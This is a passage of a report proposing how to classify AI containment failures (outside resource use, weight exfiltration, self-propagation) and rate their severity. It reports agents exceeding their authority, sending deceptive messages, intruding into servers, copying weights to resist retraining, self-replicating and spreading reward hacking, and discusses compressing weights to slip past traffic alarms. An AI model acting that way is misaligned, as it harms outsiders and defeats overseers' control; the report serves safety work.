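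Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and reports minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the cases it found. It nevertheless switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Setting | Resource | Effect | What outlasted the action |
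|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Evaluation with deliberate internet access | GitHub, a file-transfer service | Deceptive messages, and malicious code that a maintainer refused | Accounts and instructions, which later agents used |
| Package registry, probably RubyGems, May 2026 | Training | A public package library | Agents used the library as a way out | Any packages that the library had not yet removed |
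| Australian portal, June 2026 | Evaluation | A government portal, a credential | Access beyond the approved scope | Not currently known |
| ROME, 2025 | Training | The developer's own processors | Cryptocurrency mining, less capacity for training | Any coins mined |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Automated test on random webpages | A police tip form | A false statement about a murder | The tip, which stayed in the site's records |

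### Failures of authority

Cutting off internet access is practical for a test, but many agents that people use every day need it to do their jobs. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to book a gym class, which required access to the gym's booking system. The agent, which used the OpenClaw software with a Claude model, found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It then removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had never requested.

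The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) argues that this was a failure of authority, not of containment. The agent used access it legitimately had. The system checked whether the agent could call the cancellation function, but not whose booking it was cancelling. No sandbox would have prevented this, because the agent needed the connection for its permitted task. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, and preventing an agent from passing on more authority than it holds when it delegates work to another agent.

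An experiment by the company Aikido Security supports the diagnosis. The company built a copy of such a booking system, with a seven-day limit that only the web page enforced and no check on who owned a reservation. According to ClawBeat's summary, *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the agent got past the limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the two cancellations show that an ownership check would have mattered, even though the agent usually left other people's bookings alone.

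CoSAI's distinction between what an agent can reach (containment) and what it may do there (authority) is useful for deciding what to repair, but hard to apply consistently. CoSAI classifies the AISI case as a containment failure because the agent reached systems it shouldn't have been able to reach. But AISI had deliberately left those systems within reach, so the attack on the GitHub project looks like a failure of authority by CoSAI's own test. A register limited to containment failures in CoSAI's sense would include or omit AISI's 19 actions depending on who classified them.

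The effect on outsiders also didn't depend on whether the agent had broken containment. The gym member would have lost the same place on the waiting list if the agent had first broken out of a sandbox, and the maintainer of myNetwork had to deal with a campaign of deception whatever AISI's network settings were. The taxonomy therefore treats both incidents as outside resource use. Lowenstein Sandler warns that lumping the summer's incidents together will lead to the wrong remedies, so the record should also state, in a separate entry, whether the missing control concerned reach, authority or both.

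Only actions outside the sanctioned scope count as containment failures, so the term does not cover every mistake an agent makes. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking has gone outside that scope, but one that books its user into the wrong class has only made an error with something it was allowed to use. Some cases will fall in between, such as booking a permitted class earlier than the gym's rules allow. In those cases, the record should state what the user had approved and what the gym had approved.

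### Keeping a record from the other side

Biosafety rules define an exposure by what happened to the person exposed, so it counts whether a cabinet failed or the technician was working on an open bench. The use of outside systems and resources is classified the same way. The Philadelphia police count as affected because a false tip reached their website. The fact that the spam filter caught the tip affects only the incident's severity.

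The comparison is weaker for finding the people affected. A laboratory usually knows who was in the room and can offer them treatment the same day. An AI developer may not know whom its agent contacted, and those people may not realise that anything happened. Of the three disclosures that Lowenstein Sandler compares, only OpenAI's began with the affected party noticing the intrusion. The firm credits monitoring by AISI, a British government institute, with identifying the institute's case. Demir had recognised the code as malicious while the agent was still active, but he had no way of knowing that AISI was running the agent.

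Public records capture only part of this. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers the AISI case. Its field for harmed parties lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users, although according to the description above it, nobody identified any real-world harm. "Affected" would be a more accurate heading, with harm recorded separately.

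Lowenstein Sandler proposes that organisations test whether they can reconstruct an agent's instructions, model, credentials, outside contacts and approvals from records alone. A third party can't establish most of these facts, but it can establish others. Its record might look like this, with two cases filled in from the public accounts.

| Entry | Philadelphia police | Maintainer of myNetwork |
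|---|---|---|
| What did the agent use or change? | A tip form and the records behind it | The project's review process and the maintainer's time |
| Had the owner agreed? | No | No |
| When did the contact happen? | 18 July | Between 25 and 28 July |
| Who recognised a problem first? | Anthropic | A student outside the project |
| When did the operator make contact? | 7 October | Around 4 August, with GitHub's help |
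| Did anyone act on false information? | No, the site had marked the tip as spam | No, the maintainer refused the code |
| What might still be in place? | The tip, unless the police have deleted it | Copies of the agent's files or messages that GitHub could not remove |

Such a record can also be used to check the operator's version. The agent in the AISI case edited its public posts after Demir's challenge, so a copy someone else had saved before the edits would be better evidence than the posts. If the operator and the affected party both note the time, the service and the account involved, an investigator can match the two records and look for contacts that appear in only one.

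Most people affected won't know they have anything to record, so the operator usually has to give them the facts first, whether or not the law requires a report. Publishing the records is harder. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A public register could list the type of organisation and the dates, while the name stays in a confidential file.

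## Classifying weight exfiltration

An event counts as weight exfiltration once a person or a model has copied parameters out of the environment authorised to hold them. That environment is often smaller than the company's network. If a developer has approved only certain servers, copying the parameters to an employee's work laptop is exfiltration. A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its model the way it could cancel a stolen password, so the record has to show exactly how far the event got.

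### Five events that are easy to confuse

A company that says its weights were "compromised" could mean any of five things. The classification below is a proposal.

| Event | Example | Classification | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | An intruder opens the storage that holds the weights but copies nothing | Near miss | Close off the access |
| Modification | Someone retrains or edits the weights without permission | Recorded separately as modification | Restore a clean version |
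| Copy inside the authorised environment | An unapproved duplicate appears on an approved server | Near miss | Delete the duplicate |
| Copy outside it | The weights reach a laptop, a rented server or a stranger | Weight exfiltration | Very little |
| Failure to account for a copy | A backup drive is not where the records say it is | Loss | Search, and assume for now that someone may have it |

If an agent opens, alters or copies weights that its operator never approved it to touch, the event also counts as outside resource use. This makes it a containment failure even if no weights have left.

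Modifying a model can do harm even if nobody steals it. Hugging Face hosts many models that anyone may download. A thief would gain nothing by stealing those, but an altered version could reach everyone who downloads it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had changed its public models or datasets.

A model can also cause the modification without exfiltrating any weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task. The agent retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future instances of itself, although nobody had told it to train anything.

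### Outsider, insider or model

The record should list the actor separately from the event. An outsider has no approved access to the weights. An insider is anyone the developer gave access to, including contractors and customers who hold a copy under licence. In self-exfiltration, the actor is the model. The essay *Self exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* describes this as a model stealing its own weights and copying them to a server its owner doesn't control.

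*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI counts self-exfiltration as an insider threat. This makes sense for planning defences, because an employee and a model may both start from inside the perimeter. But the follow-up differs, because a company can withdraw one employee's access, whereas every other running instance of the model might attempt the same thing.

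Some cases have two actors. An outsider might trick an agent into sending the weights, or a model might persuade an employee to send them. The record should then state who started the event and who copied the weights, with "not currently known" allowed for either.

### Why a copy outside is close to irreversible

Once the weights are on someone else's hardware, the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the new holder can train them away. In Irregular's experiments, even training that an agent started on its own could remove refusals.

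Finding the thief doesn't guarantee containment, because other copies of the weights may exist. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the parameters that identifies where a copy came from, can help trace a leak but can't reverse it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found such watermarks inexpensive and reasonably robust.

There are exceptions, hence "close to". A thief may have taken an encrypted file without the key, or investigators may reach the only machine holding the stolen copy before anyone duplicates it. A stolen model also becomes less valuable as better ones appear. But a developer can't count on any of this, so most of the protection has to come before the copy leaves. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that containment may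 fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

### The case for a "loss" category

A US laboratory can report a loss without proving a theft, and the Code of Federal Regulations still requires a report even if those responsible are identified.

AI developers need the same option. After an intrusion, a developer may find that someone opened the weights storage and that the network logs for that night are missing. Without evidence of whether a copy left, recording either "exfiltration" or "no exfiltration" would be a guess. A loss entry would state that the developer can't account for the weights. The event would stay open as possible exfiltration until evidence settled it.

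Most losses of model weights would probably turn out to be harmless. *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* describes 28 possible losses that US laboratories reported between February 2003 and the end of 2006. Twelve involved shipments that were not fully carried out, and another ten were inventory discrepancies that investigators attributed to poor record-keeping. Developers should expect similar false alarms, so a register should publish losses separately from confirmed exfiltration.

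An AI scheme would need its own definitions from the start, because the US regulations contain none. USDA OIG (2025), the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture, has recommended adding them.

### What an inventory of copies would need

The comparison with laboratories is weakest at the stocktake, because copying leaves the original in place and a full count of files proves nothing. An inventory of weights therefore has to cover acts of copying as well as the copies. At a minimum it would list:

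- each saved version of the model, with a digital fingerprint of the file
- every place authorised to hold it, including backups and copies held by customers or partners
- the person responsible for each copy, and who or what can decrypt it
- every occasion on which a person or program read the full weights, with the approved job that required it
- every deletion, with evidence that it happened.

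A loss would then be any of three mismatches: a listed copy that nobody can find, an unlisted copy, or a full read of the weights that matches no approved job. Only the third could reveal a theft that left the original untouched.

A widely used model runs on many servers, each of which loads the weights into memory, so nobody could list the copies by hand. The software that starts the servers would have to log each copy automatically. An intruder with enough access might alter that log, so a second system should keep its own record.

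The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident shows why the list should exist before an incident. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family involved. On 29 July it shut down another, little-used saved version from the same family, which it had identified only after the lockdown. It also moved the family's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. The lockdown was therefore incomplete for six days, although no copy had gone missing and nothing suggests that anyone had taken the extra version. A current inventory could have shown that version on the first day.

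### How long a copy takes to leave

Weights files are large, so copying one out takes time. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, which take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits because they make large-scale copying difficult or detectable, and names Anthropic as a company that uses them.

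Compression shortens these times considerably. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) had already noted that the effective size of weights is uncertain, since developers commonly run models at half or even a quarter of their full size. Brown and colleagues went further by not requiring the compressed model to run efficiently. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a sixteenth of its size, and after some retraining its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower. They think 100-fold compression is feasible, but the evidence for that figure is weaker. It rests partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, and they did not test how well those compressed models perform.

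| Data to send | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 62.5 gigabytes, 16 times smaller | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| 10 gigabytes, 100 times smaller | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

The difference matters because a slow theft gives the developer more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues assume the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 39 per cent of the time, while one who needs 5.8 days succeeds about 94 per cent of the time.

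A daily alarm may miss a slow transfer. A connection running at 1 megabit per second sends 10.8 gigabytes a day, which would not trigger an alarm set at 20 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its original size would be complete on the sixth day. The developer also needs a running total over weeks, with a threshold based on the smallest copy that would still be useful. Keeping that total is difficult if the data is hidden among a busy service's ordinary responses.

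Compression also makes an interrupted transfer harder to classify, because the number of bytes sent can't alone show that a copy is partial. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte uncompressed, and a developer cuts the connection after 400 gigabytes have left. That is 40 per cent of the uncompressed size, but if the weights were compressed to a sixteenth of that size, 400 gigabytes could hold six complete copies.

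A workable rule is to record weight exfiltration as soon as any parameters have left containment, and to record the extent separately as partial, complete or not currently known. Recording it as partial requires evidence of what the data that left contained. If the developer can't tell whether that data included any parameters, the event counts as a loss.

### Borderline cases

A borderline case counts as weight exfiltration if the parameters themselves, exact or approximate, now exist somewhere they shouldn't, however they got there. A compressed copy counts even though its numbers differ slightly from the originals. Brown and colleagues gave random numbers the same retraining as their compressed model and got results no better than chance, so the restored model's ability came from the copied weights.

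Obtaining only part of a model's weights still counts as exfiltration, even if nobody broke into the storage, although a fragment is usually worth far less than the whole. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the exact final layer of a model just by sending it queries. Doing this without authorisation would be partial weight exfiltration through the public interface.

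*Fine-tuned adapters.* An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a larger base model behaves. Copying one counts as exfiltration of the adapter. The record should also include the base model's name and whether it is publicly available, because an adapter works only with its base model, and a thief who can download that model has the complete system.

*Unauthorised use through an interface* doesn't count as weight exfiltration, because the weights stay where they are. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner can end this use by closing access. If the hijacked model has acted on other people's systems, the owner should record outside resource use, because the owner never approved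 those actions.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The new model has its own parameters, so this isn't weight exfiltration. Classifying the two together would hide which defence had failed, since encrypting the weights doesn't prevent distillation and limiting suspicious accounts doesn't stop someone who already has the weights file. A developer may still reasonably object that distillation takes much of what made the model valuable.

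### What is on record

The best-known confirmed leaks of model weights were fairly simple. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. The Mistral case is weight exfiltration by an insider, and the LLaMA case probably is too. In both cases the developer had already let copies leave its servers, so an inventory should include copies held by customers and partners.

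None of the 2026 incidents described so far involved a confirmed theft of a developer's weights. The Hugging Face case came closest to raising the question, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and to stored secrets. OpenAI's account of what they took lists credentials, private data and source code, but no weights. Their absence from the list is reassuring, but a reconciled log of every read of the weights would be stronger evidence.

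No real-world self-exfiltration is on public record as of early December 2026, so the evidence comes from tests. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model in a few instances took fictional opportunities to copy its weights to outside servers, generally when it was about to undergo clearly harmful retraining. In 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos broke out of a test sandbox and reached the internet, but the weights were on a different computer and the model did not access them. The Opus 4 result shows that a model may try to copy its weights out under unusual pressure. Neither test measured whether a model could get past the protection around real weights.

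Developers have since made more specific commitments. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework's measures include encryption of weights in storage and in transit, multi-factor authentication, and approval by more than one person. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and said it was adding further controls on access to model weights.

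Companies that sign the EU Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, commit to defending their models against at least non-state outsiders and insiders, a group that includes the models themselves. The clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, also mentions "other expected threat actors", so protection against a foreign intelligence service depends on whether the developer expects one to attack.

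## Classifying self-propagation

An event counts as self-propagation if a new copy of an agent is running without authorisation and that copy can produce further copies. A weights file on a stranger's disk meets neither condition until a person or program runs it. An unauthorised copy that runs but can't make another meets only the first.

The conditions correspond to infection and onward transmission. In the 2023 US figures, the worker who fell ill after a laboratory release infected nobody else. If a patient can pass a disease on, health officials also have to look for people who may have caught it. Similarly, if a copy can spread, the operator also has to look for other copies, because shutting down one may leave others running.

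Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar definition in a mathematical model of AI populations. In their model, copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to the population only if it results in another active system that can help add more. But they also count existing agents that the population recruits. The taxonomy here excludes recruits because their operator started them and can normally stop them.

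Authorisation depends on what the operator approved. OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in some runs, so a sub-agent started that way is authorised. If an operator allows five sub-agents and the agent starts twenty, the extra fifteen are unauthorised and meet the first condition.

### Weights, programs and instructions

Weights, agent programs and instructions can all spread, but an instruction that passes from one agent to another doesn't create a new running copy.

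| What spreads | What it needs | Self-propagation? | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, with the program around them | A machine powerful enough to run the model | Yes, if the copy runs and can repeat the process | Shut down every copy |
| An agent program that calls a model hosted elsewhere | A connection to the model, and usually a credential | Yes, on the same terms | Cut off the model, or shut down every copy |
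| Instructions or habits | Agents that are already running | No | Remove the text wherever agents may read it, and retrain any model that has learned it |

An agent with a stolen key to a commercial model could start many copies of its program without any weights leaving the developer. The developer could stop all the copies by cancelling the key, but this wouldn't stop copies that called a model on another compromised machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, copies of the worm on weak devices used language models that it had installed on more powerful machines, so no single shutdown would have ended the spread.

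Self-propagation doesn't have to involve weight exfiltration either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents downloaded a public model's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they started on.

Instructions still need a record, because they can outlast the agents that carried them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one an idea to spread by direct message. Other agents wrote it into memory files, which remain when an agent's working context is wiped. In one run, agents left their coding task to set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

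Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in their standing instructions made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore consider the risk real but currently limited. A record of such an event should include the text, where agents stored it, which agents read it and whether anyone has removed it.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure transmission with the reproduction number, R, the average number of further cases each case causes. For an agent, R is the number of times a copy tries to replicate before it stops, multiplied by the chance that an attempt produces a working copy.

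Suppose that each copy makes 20 attempts and 4 per cent of them succeed. R is then 20 × 0.04, or 0.8. One copy leads to an average of 0.8 copies in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first copy, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

Chain lengths vary widely around the average. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of unlikely events, about 45 per cent of chains end with the first copy, while a few grow well past five copies. A chain of a dozen copies is therefore weak evidence that R is above 1.

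At a success rate of 6 per cent, R is 1.2 and the expected total has no limit. A chain can still die out by bad luck while it is small. It does so only if the chain from every new copy also dies out, which under the Poisson model means that the chance of extinction, q, satisfies

q = e^(−1.2 × (1 − q))

The solution below 1 is about 0.69, so a chain that starts from one copy has a 69 per cent chance of dying out and a 31 per cent chance of sustained growth. With three independent copies at the start, the chance of sustained growth rises to about 68 per cent. Faster shutdown reduces that chance. If defenders stopped each copy after 16 attempts instead of 20, R would fall to 0.96.

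The calculation assumes that copies succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for agents that share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka model a population that works together on each attempt to expand. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with the number of agents, N. Success adds an average of κ agents for each existing one, and over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members. It grows when

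κ × p(N) > μ

The population can therefore shrink when it is small and grow when it is large, although no individual agent has become more capable. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow, but agents in a group of 16 achieve only 10 per cent. The population grows only above a critical size of about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and could wrongly conclude that a population of a thousand would shrink too. The numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current agents are near such a threshold.

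Shared weaknesses can also help defenders, because copies that depend on the same account or software flaw may all stop together. The Poisson model does not account for this, because it treats failures as independent. The success rate also changes over time, as agents run out of easy targets or find new methods. The experimental worm, for example, read published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

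An infected person usually stops being infectious, but software also has no natural equivalent of recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices, or restart once defenders relax their containment measures. So a week without new copies could mean only that the existing ones are dormant.

Darwinian evolution is less of a concern for AI agents than for biological agents. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a weights file replicates a model without such evolution, because the copy is perfect. An agent can still rewrite its program or pass on a better method, so its reproduction number, R, may rise anyway.

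### What replication tests have found

Early tests measured the skills needed for self-propagation separately. The UK institute's RepliBench (2025) covered obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up a model on new hardware and persisting there. In 15 of the 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries, according to Air and colleagues. These results didn't show that the model could complete the whole sequence, since failure at one step is enough to stop it.

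Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model and the agent program there. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new model answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
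| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |

The two Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Whether this is *self*-propagation depends on what counts as the agent. A reasonable rule is to classify it as self-propagation if the agent's program and goal carry over, and to name the new model in the record. But the Qwen copy would have to meet the second condition with its own abilities, which may be much weaker than those of the Claude model that installed it.

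Only some of the tests covered onward transmission. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked a second target, 10 of 114 runs (9 per cent) produced another working copy. At the third target, 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal (6 per cent) produced one. The researchers' software started the next round in most of these runs. When the agent had to start it, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and a smaller one in 1 of 16.

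Qwen3.6-27B also completed one chain across four machines on three continents from a single prompt. It made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

At the second target's success rate, a copy would need at least 12 equally easy targets for R to exceed 1. Refusals matter a lot at the third target, where the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. A copy that refuses doesn't spread, and counting refusals as failures reduces the rate to 1.4 per cent and raises the required number of targets to 71. The lower rate is the better estimate for an agent acting on its own, but someone who deliberately launched a worm would look for wording that avoids refusals.

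These targets were easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple weakness and no other defences, and the prompt included the target's address. A real target would also need a suitable graphics processor (GPU) and, for the larger Qwen model, about 119 gigabytes of storage. But companies have released stronger models since, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes.

The worm experiment gave the agents more targets and more time. It consisted of 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached up to seven generations. It used a model small enough to run on a single GPU.

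Dividing new copies by total copies would give a misleading R for this experiment. If each machine held one copy, an average run had 21.4 copies, and all but the first were new, so the ratio is 20.4/21.4, or 0.95. This ratio is below 1 for any chain that has ended, however fast it grew, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent. An investigator should estimate R from the early generations, before the worm has used up most of its targets.

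The researchers authorised all these copies, so the tests are evidence of ability and don't count as incidents. Evidence that agents would replicate unprompted is weaker. According to Air and colleagues, success on the UK institute's replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

### Movement, recruitment and imitation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "self-migrating command-and-control" on public services during the July intrusion. Command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines and collects the results. Moving this channel from one host to another doesn't add a running copy of the agent, though it may look as if the agent is spreading. Even if several channels operated at once, they could all have served agents that OpenAI had started.

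Siddik treats autonomous command-and-control as a separate class, though on evidence he marks as preliminary. This taxonomy classifies it as outside resource use. It would become self-propagation only if one of the new hosts ran a copy of an agent that could set up more copies, and Hugging Face did not report such a copy.

The message board that OpenAI's agents built also fails the first condition. It outlasted individual runs and drew in about 1,200 agents, but these came from batches that OpenAI had launched. According to METR, a later agent with the same task as the board's founder became its designated "successor". OpenAI had started both agents, so the successor was not a descendant. Its instructions did spread, since 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it. Crawley and Tanaka would count such recruits as population growth, which is useful for predicting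 how strong the group will become. An incident record can give separate counts for recruits and unauthorised copies.

Cheating can spread between agents even when no agent recruits another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass, and banned them from writing code to fit the test. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid examined how seeing each other's work affected their behaviour. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

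In a more controlled comparison, the effect was smaller but still large. When Vaid planted the record, a single accepted cheat raised the main model's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. The starting rate was probably high because the agents were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, which was enough to make many of them cheat without an example.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 per cent where they posted warnings.

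This isn't self-propagation, although it looks like an epidemic, because no agent started another. Whether cheating carried over to a new problem depended on the set-up. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on the next problem, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the tests.

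The event would still belong in a record, because the remedy is different from shutting down copies. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. The record should therefore state whether the bad example is still visible to other agents, even if someone has marked it as rejected. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting the example would stop the spread.

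### One copy or sustained spread

A register could start counting at any of four points.

| Threshold | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|
| Any unauthorised running copy | Treats a dead end like a copy that can spread |
| A copy that can produce further copies | Misses copies whose ability nobody has established |
| A copy that has already produced another | Misses copies that someone stopped in time, and dormant ones |
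| Sustained growth, with R above 1 | Misses chains that die out, and groups still too small to grow |

This report proposes the second threshold. Requiring sustained growth would exclude the example with R at 0.8, even though it produces five instances on average, possibly on five different organisations' machines. It would also delay classification until several generations had appeared. Even a chain that ended would not show that R was below 1, because most chains that begin with one copy die out even at R = 1.2.

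Counting every unauthorised copy as self-propagation would be simpler and need less evidence, but it would remove the distinction between infection and onward transmission. A copy that can't reproduce is still a containment failure. If it runs on someone else's machine, it counts as outside resource use, and if non-public weights left with it, it also counts as weight exfiltration. The record can show that the copy met the first condition for self-propagation, so that anyone who prefers the lower threshold can count it.

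The proposed threshold is difficult to apply because it depends on whether a copy can spread. An investigator should check whether the copy has a working model, the agent program, instructions to continue and a route to another machine, and may be able to test it in an isolated environment. A low success rate is enough to meet the threshold, because a copy that succeeds once in fifty attempts can still spread if nobody stops it. If the evidence is missing, the second condition should be recorded as "not currently known", and the operator should search for further copies as if it were met. The record should also include the number of copies found, the number of generations and the date of the last search, since a dormant copy may turn up later.

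## Rating how severe a failure is

The kind of failure is a poor guide to its severity. The intrusion into Hugging Face and the false tip to the Philadelphia police both involved outside resource use, but the intrusion gave agents administrator-level access to a company's servers, while the tip left a single message marked as spam. Ranking the four kinds wouldn't solve this, because weight exfiltration that takes only an adapter for a public model may do less damage than outside resource use that lasts three days inside a stranger's production systems. A record therefore needs a severity rating that doesn't depend on the kind of failure.

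### What to measure

Seven axes cover most of what people mean when they call an incident serious. The selection is a proposal.

| Axis | Question | Evidence | When it is usually available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many outside systems, organisations and people did the event touch? | The agent's logs, matched with the records of those affected | A first count within days, often revised later |
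| Third-party harm | What did outsiders lose? | Accounts from the people affected | Days to months |
| Persistence | Is anything still running or still usable? | A search for live accounts, credentials and copies | Provisional until the search ends |
| Reversibility | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Backups, deletion records, revoked credentials | Days for an altered file, perhaps never for a copied one |
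| Capability | What could the model involved do? | Capability tests, and a note of which safeguards were off | Often before the event |
| Barriers left | What still stood between the event and something worse? | The system's design and network records | After a technical investigation |
| First to notice | Did the operator find out first, or someone else? | Dated alerts and messages | Once both sides compare dates |

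Reach is the number of systems and people affected, not the number of actions taken. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That number mainly reflects how fast an agent works, since a program can send thousands of requests to one server.

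Persistence and reversibility are easy to confuse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, define persistence as how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. Cancelling a stolen password interrupts the harm at once, so its persistence is low. But the harm can't be fully reversed if someone has already used the password to read the owner's files.

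The capability axis matters because a barrier that stops one model may not stop the next. IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle as the July agents and given up.

Who first noticed a failure shows whether the operator's monitoring worked, and so how likely it is that other events went unseen, though it doesn't change the harm already done. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began the transcript review that uncovered its incidents, but the earliest incidents dated from April.

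Outsiders can rarely fill in the whole table. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the model's written reasoning. A journalist may therefore be able to rate the harm but not the number of barriers left.

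### Scales that rate the hazard

Biosafety's best-known scale, the four risk groups, rates pathogens rather than events. It sorts them by how serious a disease they cause and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. The US select agent form grades events but gives no criteria for the grades.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* resembles the risk groups because its thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

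An event can still be evidence about which threshold a model has reached. After the Hugging Face intrusion, one interviewee in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading of the threshold. The models had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker). But the threshold's wording includes such exploits "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models had met it.

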